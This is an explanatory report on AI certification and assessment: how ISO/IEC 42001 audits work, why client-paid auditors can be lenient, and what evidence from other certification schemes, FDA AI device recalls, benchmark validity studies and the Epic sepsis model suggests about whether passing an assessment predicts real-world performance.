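Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can't audit the management system adequately without this material, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. Otherwise the audit can go ahead, and the client may be certified without any auditor having seen the code. An auditor who hasn't read the code can still confirm that a second engineer reviewed every change to it, but can't tell whether the reviews were any good.

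### Documents first, then practice

In stage 1, the auditors mainly review the company's AI policy, risk assessment and other documents that ISO/IEC 42001 calls for, to judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. They write a report and warn the company about anything they might treat as a failure in stage 2. The certifier considers the company's need to fix these problems when it schedules stage 2, so a certificate doesn't show that the company was already following the standard when the audit began.

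In stage 2, the auditors check whether the management system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. NABCB lists the methods they must use: interviews, observation of people at work, and review of documents and records. The list does not include testing the AI system, though auditors may use other methods.

Suppose the maker of the CV tool requires an engineer to test each new version and a manager to approve it only if accuracy is at least 90%. An auditor picks some versions, asks for the test reports, and checks the figures, dates and signatures. If the company released a version that scored 88%, the auditor has found a breach of the procedure. If every version scored at least 90%, the company passes this part of the audit, even if the tool misses more than half of the suitable applicants.

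The auditor can press further if the company's own risk assessment mentions overlooked applicants, because one objective of the audit under ISO/IEC 42006 is to ensure that the company has identified the controls its assessment shows to be necessary.

Auditors look at only a sample of the evidence. Suppose a company has released 60 versions and has no test report for six of them. An auditor who picks eight versions at random has a 41% chance of picking none of the six. Auditors can improve their odds by choosing records that look risky, such as versions released just before a big sale, but they will still miss some failures. They must tell the client that their evidence came from a sample, both at the closing meeting and in their report. Certificates don't have to include this warning, so a buyer who sees only the certificate may not realise that the auditor checked only a sample.

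### What happens when auditors find a failure

A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. The auditor must link each nonconformity to a specific requirement and describe the evidence, but must not suggest a cause or a solution, because they would later have to audit a solution they had proposed.

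Before it grants a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the client's plan for correcting it, so a client can hold a valid certificate while it is still fixing minor nonconformities.

The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return for a surveillance visit at least once in each calendar year, the first within 12 months of the decision to certify. These visits need not cover the whole management system, but they must cover internal audits, complaints, changes and progress on earlier nonconformities. If the lead auditor reports no serious problem, the certifier can keep the certificate in force without the independent decision required for initial certification. In the third year,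 the auditors reassess the whole system before the certificate expires.

Between visits, the certifier depends on the client to report changes that could affect the management system. NABCB's examples include new owners, different key staff and major changes to processes, but not a new AI model. If the maker of the CV tool replaced its model a month after the audit and followed its own procedure for changes, the certifier might not hear about it until the next visit.

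Certifiers can also make short-notice or unannounced visits to investigate complaints, so a rejected job applicant could complain to the certifier. The certifier would consider whether the company's management system was effective, but would not decide whether the applicant deserved an interview. Certifiers must suspend a certificate if the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses surveillance visits.

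### Who the auditors are and how long they have

Under ISO/IEC 42006, every auditor needs education or training equivalent to a university degree and at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection. At least one year of work must relate to AI systems. Each auditor must also have completed 24 hours of relevant training and, within the last five years, at least ten days of auditing or three management system audits.

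One year of AI experience is not much for questioning a company's machine-learning engineers. ISO/IEC partly make up for this by setting requirements for the audit team as a whole. The team must understand the client's technology and be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the relevant part of the management system. It can bring a technical expert, who may advise the auditors but may not act as an auditor.

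Lead auditors need more experience, but few people had audited AI management systems when ISO/IEC published these rules in July 2025. For up to two years after the year of publication, lead auditors can therefore count three information security audits in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. This means that someone who has mostly audited information security can lead an audit of an AI management system in 2026.

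The time available depends mainly on how many people work on AI and what the organisation does with it. The accounting firm Sensiba gives these figures, which it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006:

| People working on AI | Auditor days for an AI producer | Auditor days for an organisation with several roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 17.5 |

If the maker of the CV tool has 50 people working on AI and only produces AI, two auditors would each have a working week. If it also uses other companies' AI, each would have another day and a half. In that time they have to cover every clause of the standard and write their report. Audit time grows much more slowly than the organisation. A producer with 150 people working on AI gets only 30% more auditor days than one with 50, so its auditors can look at a smaller share of what it does.

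### How to read a certificate

NABCB's checklist includes the details that a certificate must show. A certificate for the maker of the CV tool, here given an invented name, might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example | What a buyer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Is this the AI standard, or a different one such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security? |
| Organisation | Sample Hiring Ltd, Leeds | Is this the legal entity that will sign the contract, or a sister company? |
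| Scope | Development and support of CV-screening software | Does the scope include the product on offer? A new tool for scoring video interviews would fall outside it. |
| Statement of applicability | Version 3 | Which controls did the company leave out, and why? |
| Certifier | Name, address and mark, perhaps with an accreditation symbol | Has an accreditation body approved this certifier for ISO/IEC 42001? |
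| Dates | 2 March 2026 to 1 March 2029 | Has the certificate expired, or has the certifier suspended it? |
| Limitation | Does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services | Does the company's advertising suggest that its product is certified? |

Exclusions are easy to miss because the certificate need not list them. A buyer has to work out from the scope what the auditors did not cover. The certificate gives only the version number of the statement of applicability, so a buyer has to ask for the document itself to see which controls the company left out.

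Because the accreditation symbol is optional, a buyer should look up the certifier in the accreditation body's records, then ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid and what it covers. The certifier has to answer, except in rare cases where the client has asked it to limit access to this information, for example for security reasons.

Announcements of certification usually contain less information than the certificates. BSI, for instance, promotes Miro, an online whiteboard company, as one of the first of its kind to gain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Miro's customers would need the certificate to find out which of its AI features are in scope.

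A certified company can say on its packaging that it has a certified management system, as long as it names the standard and the certifier and doesn't imply that the product itself is certified. It can't put the certifier's mark on the product, its packaging or a laboratory report. An advertisement that called the CV tool "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" would break these rules, and the certifier would have to act on it.

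Certification is still at an early stage. BSI says on its ISO/IEC 42001 page that more than 100 organisations are working with it to gain certification, though some may never be certified.

### CEDAR-42001 and the Cruise crash

Auditors record their findings against clauses of the standard, so even a buyer with the full audit report might struggle to learn which part of the AI system needed attention. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, June 2026) proposes a remedy for AI that controls physical machines, such as robots and self-driving cars. Its method keeps the auditor's finding on each requirement and adds a separate diagnosis.

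They first broke clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 questions. For each question, an assessor records the evidence, and software applies fixed rules to classify the result as conformity, an opportunity for improvement, a minor or major nonconformity, or not assessed. The second stage leaves that result alone and adds four things:

- the part of the system concerned, which can be the organisation's governance or one of seven technical layers, such as sensing, decision-making or human supervision
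- the maturity of the practice, based on scores from 0 to 4 for how well the company documents it, carries it out, monitors it, improves it and connects it with the rest of the system
- the level of maturity that the risk calls for
- a recommended action

Surve and colleagues tried the method on Meridian, an imaginary company that runs mobile robots. They wrote its records themselves and gave it good emergency stops but no monitoring of how its AI models performed in use. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 90%. Only 49 of those 143 practices counted as "high assurance", meaning their scores for monitoring, improvement and connection averaged at least 2.5. When the researchers set the threshold in other ways, the share varied from 22% to 46%.

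These figures show that a company can meet a requirement with a practice it barely monitors, but they can't show how common this is, because the researchers invented both the company and the scoring rules. Despite Meridian's 90%, a real certifier would have refused it a certificate until the company had corrected all seven of its major nonconformities.

The researchers also applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi stopped, then began pulling over, as programmed, while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Cruise could not have held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the time, because ISO/IEC did not publish the standard until that December.

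Surve and colleagues found enough public evidence to answer 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities, which fell into four groups. The company's governance was poor at communication and at escalating problems. The perception software lost track of where the pedestrian was, the decision-making software moved the car when it should have stayed still, and the remote staff could not step in before the manoeuvre ended.

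The extra diagnosis is most useful when two findings have the same severity but need different fixes, which a list of clauses and severities would not make obvious. Cruise's incomplete disclosure of the accident and the car's pullover manoeuvre were both major nonconformities. Fixing the first requires changes to how managers report incidents, while fixing the second requires engineers to redesign and retest the control software.

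The 50 nonconformities are weak evidence about Cruise as a whole, because investigators write about what went wrong and seldom describe routine work that went well. The researchers also knew the outcome and used the same reports to score the company and interpret the scores, so the exercise doesn't show that an auditor would have found these weaknesses before the crash. Nobody has tested whether independent assessors would give the same scores. The method relies on audit evidence, so a company would still need engineers to test its perception software, though the diagnosis could help the company decide which tests to run first.

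### Who pays the auditor?

All of this depends on auditors reporting what they find. The client chooses and pays the certifier, so a certifier that refuses too many certificates may lose business to a more lenient one.

ISO and IEC try to limit this conflict of interest. Certifiers may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits. They may not suggest that certification will be easier if the client hires a particular consultant. They must show that financial pressure does not compromise their impartiality, and the people who decide on a certificate can't be the ones who did the audit. But both groups usually work for the same certifier, which the client pays. The client also learns the auditors' names in advance and can object to them.

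It is not known how much this arrangement distorts AI audits, but there is strong evidence from another field. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the cost of taking all the measurements at most of them. Before the experiment, auditors and factories told the researchers that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then roughly $200.

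The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit. The researchers randomly chose half of the factories in each region for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
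3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors who reported more accurately earned more.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, engineers made unannounced checks at a random sample of these factories too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

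Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would arouse less suspicion than very low ones. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file such a false report, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the factory was not paying them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

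About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than it would otherwise have been. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

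The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy in an audit of a management system, because two auditors may honestly disagree about whether a company's impact assessment was thorough enough. An auditor who reports half the pollution that an engineer finds at the same chimney a week later would have to explain the difference. Regulators could copy the Gujarat system more closely for tests of AI systems. For the CV tool, they could assign a laboratory at random, pay it from a common fund, and have a second laboratory repeat some of the tests on fresh CVs. They would first need an agreed measure and pass mark, which Gujarat's regulator already had.

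### Would accreditation or rotation be enough?

An accreditation body checks the certifier. In NABCB's document review, the certifier lists its procedure for each requirement, and assessors mark each one as compliant or not. An accreditation body can also send observers to watch an audit. These checks should catch certifiers that employ unqualified auditors or skip stage 2. They are less likely to catch an auditor who tends to give paying clients the benefit of the doubt, since that auditor can be stricter while being observed.

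Rotation requires the client to change auditors every few years. A new auditor has no friendships with the client's staff and no earlier verdict to defend. But if the client chooses the replacement, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win work.

Gujarat had versions of both safeguards, accreditation and rotation, before the experiment. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their right to work. The 29% of false reports came from auditors working under these rules. This suggests that accreditation and rotation work poorly when the client still picks and pays the auditor and nobody repeats the auditor's checks. It doesn't prove that they are useless, because the regulator barely reviewed the reports and the system might have been worse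 without them.

### The allegations against Delve

Software companies are now also part of this relationship. Delve, an American start-up, sells a platform that helps companies gather evidence for an audit. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. The allegations concerned ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, an American scheme under which accountants report on a company's security controls. According to The Tech (2026), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the writer was a former Delve client who used the name DeepDelver.

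Delve denied the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. The company said that it does not issue compliance reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own conclusions. Customers can choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. Delve also said that the pre-written policies and meeting minutes on its platform are templates for customers to adapt, and that its competitors offer them too.

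In a later, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. He said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, had stopped automating anything that interacted with audits, and was offering all active customers a free re-audit. But he called many of the claims fabricated or taken out of context, and said the evidence suggested that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen its data.

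The published statements don't settle whether anyone committed fraud, but Delve's own description shows how an auditor can come to depend on someone other than the client. An audit firm in such a network may get much of its work through the platform, which has promised its customers a quick and easy process. ISO/IEC's rules forbid certifiers to market their audits jointly with a consultancy's services, but it isn't obvious whether a software platform counts as a consultancy.

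The companies that relied on the reports may have the most to lose. IANS warns that they could face legal liability and regulatory action if the certificates turn out to be flawed. A free re-audit could show whether the certificates are sound, provided that the new auditor does not also depend on Delve for clients.

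## Do certified organisations and approved products perform better?

Suppose CV-screening tools from certified companies miss 10% of suitable applicants on average, while tools from uncertified companies miss 20%. Certification may have caused the difference, if preparing for the audit made companies test their tools more carefully. But careful companies may be more likely to apply for a certificate, and their tools might have missed only 10% even without one. Researchers call this second explanation a selection effect.

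An employer choosing a tool might not care which explanation is right, because the certificate points to a better tool either way, but a government considering compulsory certification should care a great deal. If selection explains the whole difference, careless companies will get certified too without improving their tools, and employers will no longer be able to use the certificate to find careful companies.

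### Separating cause from selection

An experiment would be the most convincing test. A government could recruit 200 companies that want a certificate, pay for a random 100 of them to get it now, and have the others wait two years. A laboratory would test all 200 companies' tools at the start and again after two years, without knowing which companies had certificates. Random selection should make the two groups about equally careful at the start. The researchers would have to keep companies that gave up before the audit in their original group. Those companies are probably the weakest, so leaving them out would make certification look more effective than it is.

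The Gujarat pollution experiment can't show whether audits are better than no audits, because every factory in it had one.

Researchers who study certification usually have to work with companies that decided for themselves whether to apply. They can compare each certified company with a similar uncertified one, or look for an outside event that pushed certain companies into certification. Both methods help, but neither is as reliable as assigning certification at random.

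### ISO 9001 and ISO 14001

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used the first method to study ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. In a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, those that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business afterwards than those that did not.

Matching can account for recorded differences, such as size or industry, but not for unrecorded ones, such as managers' ambition. Survival also measures the company rather than its products. Some large customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate could keep a company in business by winning it contracts, even if its products stayed the same. Levine and Toffel were mainly interested in employees, and looked at employment, earnings, and health and safety.

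ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, offers a closer test because researchers can compare certification with pollution. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets requirements for how an organisation manages itself but lets each organisation set its own targets. The results have been inconsistent. Yin and Schmeidler (2009), in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, list two studies that found certified facilities improved their environmental performance and two that reached the opposite conclusion. Of six more studies that compared certified management systems with uncertified ones, two found that certification helped and four found that it added little.

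Yin and Schmeidler suspected that the results varied because facilities with the same certificate were doing very different things. In 2005 and 2006 they surveyed all 3,196 holders of US certificates. About 40% of the facilities in their final sample said they had built the standard into their daily operations to a large extent, while almost 11% said they had made little or no effort to do so. The respondents were environmental managers, who had reason to exaggerate their facilities' efforts, so the second figure may be too low.

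The survey also covered what Yin and Schmeidler call performance management, which means setting clear goals, measuring progress towards them and checking that the facility keeps meeting them. ISO 14001 lets each facility decide how far to do this. On five-point scales, facilities that scored one point higher for performance management reported about 0.3 points more environmental improvement since certification. Those that scored one point higher for daily use of the standard reported about 0.2 points more. Both links remained after Yin and Schmeidler controlled for industry, size and time since certification.

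The evidence has several weaknesses. Only about 13% of certificate holders replied, and those who did may have been the most enthusiastic. The same manager rated both the facility's efforts and its results, so a manager who viewed the facility favourably could have rated both too highly, although a statistical check found no sign of this. Yin and Schmeidler had wanted to use official data on toxic releases instead, but most respondents didn't supply the number needed to find their facility in the database. Because every facility surveyed was certified, the survey can't show how certified facilities compare with uncertified ones.

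Research comparing certified and uncertified facilities found no significant overall difference in environmental performance, but certified facilities that implemented the standard well did better. A buyer can't tell from the certificate how well a facility has implemented the standard.

Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, addressed selection more directly, using data on toxic releases from American factories that make transport equipment. They used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects a company's pollution only by affecting whether it gets certified. For example, a foreign carmaker might start demanding certificates from its suppliers for reasons unrelated to pollution. Some suppliers would then get certified only because of that demand, and a researcher could see whether their releases fell. If the carmaker also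 demanded cleaner factories, the method would wrongly credit the certificate with that improvement. Nemati and colleagues concluded that encouraging large firms to adopt ISO 14001 might be an effective policy, which is some evidence of a real effect, but only for larger firms in one industry.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, is more specific than the management standards. It covers five areas of technical security controls meant to stop common cyber attacks. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, describes two levels. At the basic level, organisations assess themselves and have their answers verified. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, independent testers also examine a sample of the organisation's systems. A Plus certificate is valid for one year.

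In a speech on the tenth anniversary of Cyber Essentials, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said that organisations with the certificate were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it. Clark concluded that the scheme was working, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Insurance claims are a good outcome to study because they usually mean that something went wrong and cost money. But just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations had a certificate, which is less than 1%, so those that volunteered are probably unusual in other ways too.

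It is possible to get a similar figure from a scheme that has no effect at all. Suppose careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim in a given year and careless ones have a 10% chance. Only careful organisations get certified, and 90% of the uncertified ones are careless. The uncertified group will then have a claim rate of 9.1%:

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1%

The certified group's rate is 1%, which is 89% lower, even though the certificate changed nothing.

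These assumptions are rather extreme. If careless organisations were only three times as likely to make a claim, selection could produce a difference of at most 67%. So the controls may well prevent some attacks, but we can't tell how many from the 92% figure. It would be better to track the same organisations before and after certification, and compare them with similar ones that had not yet applied. Insurers could also compare the two levels of the scheme, which would give some idea of whether independent testing adds anything to self-assessment.

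### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

Car emissions tests give a numerical result, and the outcome on the road is easy to measure. EU law sets CO₂ targets for carmakers, and the European Commission uses official values from laboratory tests to determine whether they comply. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compares those values with fuel consumption on the road.

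In 2017 the EU introduced a more realistic test, called WLTP. In 2018 the gap between official and real emissions was 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one (newmobility.news, 2024). The new test therefore made the official figures much more accurate at first, but by 2022 the gap had grown to 14% (Clean Energy Wire, 2024). Official emissions fell by about 7.3% between 2018 and 2022, while emissions on the road fell by only 2.3%.

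Suppose the average new car in 2018 had an official value of 100 grams per kilometre but actually emitted 108. Four years later, the official value would have fallen by more than 7 grams, to about 93, and actual emissions by about 2.5 grams, to about 105.5.

ACEA, the European carmakers' association, replied that the laboratory test is mainly meant to let customers compare cars, and that real consumption depends on traffic, weather, terrain and driving style. It also objected that cars had been reporting their own fuel consumption only since 2021, too short a time to establish a trend (e-mc2.gr, *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*). The first point explains why there is a gap, but not why it grew. If cars always used a fixed proportion more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, the percentage gap would have stayed the same. The most likely explanation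 is that carmakers made changes that cut fuel consumption more in the test than on the road, although drivers' habits could also have changed.

Laboratory results had also improved faster than road results under the old test, and *From Laboratory to Road* (2015) found the gap widening year after year. Under a new test, the gap can start small and grow as manufacturers learn how to score well on it.

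Plug-in hybrids, which can run on either electricity or petrol, have a much larger gap. In 2023 they emitted about five times their official value on average, and the gap had grown by 50% in two years, according to the ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*. The main reason was that the official calculation overestimated how much of the driving would be electric, an error that would remain even if the laboratory measured both engines perfectly. Plug-in hybrids made up 9% of new cars registered in Europe in 2025, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026), so the error now affects many cars.

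Independent checks on the road may limit the problem. Uwe Tietge of the ICCT told CleanTechnica (2017) that the gap had grown much less in the United States, where independent testing of cars in use had been standard for years. The US and Europe also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence at best. But it fits the findings from Gujarat, where auditors reported more honestly when someone might repeat their measurements.

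### What to expect from ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is similar enough to ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 that research on those standards is a reasonable guide to what to expect. Based on that research, certified AI companies may perform better than others on average, with a lot of variation between those that use the standard every day and those that mostly just keep the documents on file.

A direct study would need error rates for AI systems from certified and uncertified companies, measured the same way before and after certification. Those figures are hard to get because companies choose their own metrics and the standard is still new. Researchers would probably have to buy or borrow the systems and run the tests themselves.

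### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are easier to study, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists of recalls and of the AI devices it has authorised. Authorisation, unlike certification, is a regulator's permission to sell a particular product. It does not mean that the device's maker conforms to ISO/IEC 42001.

Nearly all AI medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, but doesn't have to test it on new patients first. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, point out that the older device may itself have little evidence behind it, so the gap in evidence can pass from one product to the next.

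Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorised AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been recalled, many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

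Lee and colleagues then looked at whether the FDA's public summaries reported any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, about 10% of the others would have one. The calculation allowed for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

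The type of company had an even stronger association, with devices from publicly listed companies having 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with those from unlisted companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch products too quickly. Another possibility is that listed companies sell more units, so more people can notice a fault.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, with data up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation.

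| Type of device | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information about studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

In the raw figures, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be in the recalled group, which agrees with the earlier study. But the difference shrank when Ren and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Devices with missing information about studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Ren and colleagues counted this as a sign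 of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability, rather than the usual 95%.

The strongest association was with hardware. A scanner can overheat or break for reasons unrelated to its AI, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this. If devices with hardware are also less likely to have a clinical study, part of the 2.8 figure reflects hardware failures rather than untested software.

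There are also reasons to think the newer estimate is too low. The statistical method pulls weak associations towards zero to avoid false alarms when there are many possible factors and few recalls. The model also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after the device went on sale. If poor testing leads to problems in use, and those problems lead to recalls, adjusting for them hides some of the harm from poor testing. The true figure could easily lie between the two studies' estimates.

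A reported clinical study can also be a fairly undemanding standard. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that, of the 13 recalled devices with such a study, only four had published details of the study's design.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of performance. A company that monitors its products closely may recall more of them than one that ignores complaints. A device that misses one tumour in five might never be recalled if nobody checks the patients it cleared. Because every device in both studies had FDA authorisation, the studies can't show whether authorised devices perform better than unauthorised ones.

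Patient outcomes would be more useful evidence, but very few companies have studied them. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked at all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 to a registered clinical trial. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy. The researchers relied on links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some trials. They also caution that the FDA monitors devices in ways the public can't see. Still, a hospital will rarely find a trial that tested whether one of these devices helps patients.

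### Which requirements have the best evidence?

The best evidence is for independent checks of what an auditor or manufacturer reports. An experiment in Gujarat tested such checks, but it introduced them together with other changes and concerned factories rather than software.

The evidence for clinical testing before sale is weaker, but it comes from AI products. Both recall studies found more recalls among devices without reported clinical testing, with estimates ranging from about a third more to nearly three times as many. Neither study can rule out that better companies simply do more testing.

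The benefit of a management system seems to depend on how the organisation uses it. Under ISO 14001, managers reported greater improvement when their organisations set measurable goals and tracked progress, but this evidence is self-reported. Certification itself is much less consistently linked to environmental results. ISO 9001 is linked to company survival, which does not show how well a company's products work. Specific technical controls may have a greater effect, but the 92% figure for Cyber Essentials is probably inflated by selection.

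A numerical limit can also improve products. Cars did become slightly cleaner on the road, but by less than a third of what the official figures suggested. If regulators set a pass mark for CV tools, scores on the laboratory's CVs will probably rise faster than the tools' performance on real applicants, unless somebody keeps checking that performance too.

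## Why do AI systems that passed an assessment fail in use?

A bigger test makes a bad system less likely to pass by luck. It doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing, if conditions in use differ from those in the laboratory, if the operator chooses different settings, or if the developer changes the system afterwards.

The CV tool could fail in all four ways. The laboratory measured whether the tool agreed with recruiters, who may be poor judges of warehouse workers. Real applicants' CVs may be very different from the ones the laboratory used. The employer might raise the score that an applicant needs to get an interview, and an update to the tool might change the scores it gives.

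### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Construct validity is how well a test score supports a claim about what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) studies it in benchmarks for language models, dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the correct one. A model that had memorised the answers would score well without reasoning, while one that reasoned correctly might lose marks for writing "twelve" instead of "12".

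Psychologists often test things they can't observe directly, such as personality, so they developed several ways to check construct validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict later performance, so applicants the CV tool rates highly should do the job well. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if its scores don't simply track a different ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the last two checks to examine 56 AI benchmarks.

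Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They recorded how each paper defined, tested and scored its subject.

| What the experts found | Share of benchmarks |
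|---|---|
| The paper defined what it was measuring | 78.2% |
| The paper gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The paper compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| The paper used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| All the questions came from whatever data were readily available | 12.3% |
| The benchmark used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

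Of the definitions that papers did give, 47.8% were contested. Two companies could both report high scores for "harmlessness" and mean different things by it.

Convenient data can also make a test easier than it looks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A high score on that exam is weak evidence that a model can calculate correctly with awkward numbers.

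A buyer who sees a benchmark score can't assume that anyone has checked what it measures. However, the review doesn't show that almost half of the benchmarks are invalid, since some researchers may have had good evidence and left it out. The experts' judgements were also somewhat subjective, and when two of them reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

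Validating a system for its intended purpose, as CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 requires, could reveal this problem. An assessor could ask the maker of the CV tool for evidence that recruiters' opinions predict performance at work.

Collecting that evidence would take time. Suppose an employer ran the tool on the CVs of its next 200 warehouse recruits, hid the marks from everyone who hired or supervised them, and compared the marks with performance reviews after six months. Running the software would cost little, but the provider would wait more than six months for the results. The study would also cover only people the employer had hired, so it couldn't show how well the rejected applicants would have done.

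### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

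Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was only 0.63. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, the results were:

| | Patient developed sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
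| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

The change of hospital may not explain the whole drop. When Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. By then, doctors may already have ordered tests and antibiotics, and the model's scores could reflect those orders. A high score that late shows the model can recognise sepsis, but it is not much use as a warning.

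According to the health news site STAT, Epic revised the model in 2022. The company changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The Michigan results therefore can't show how well the current version works.

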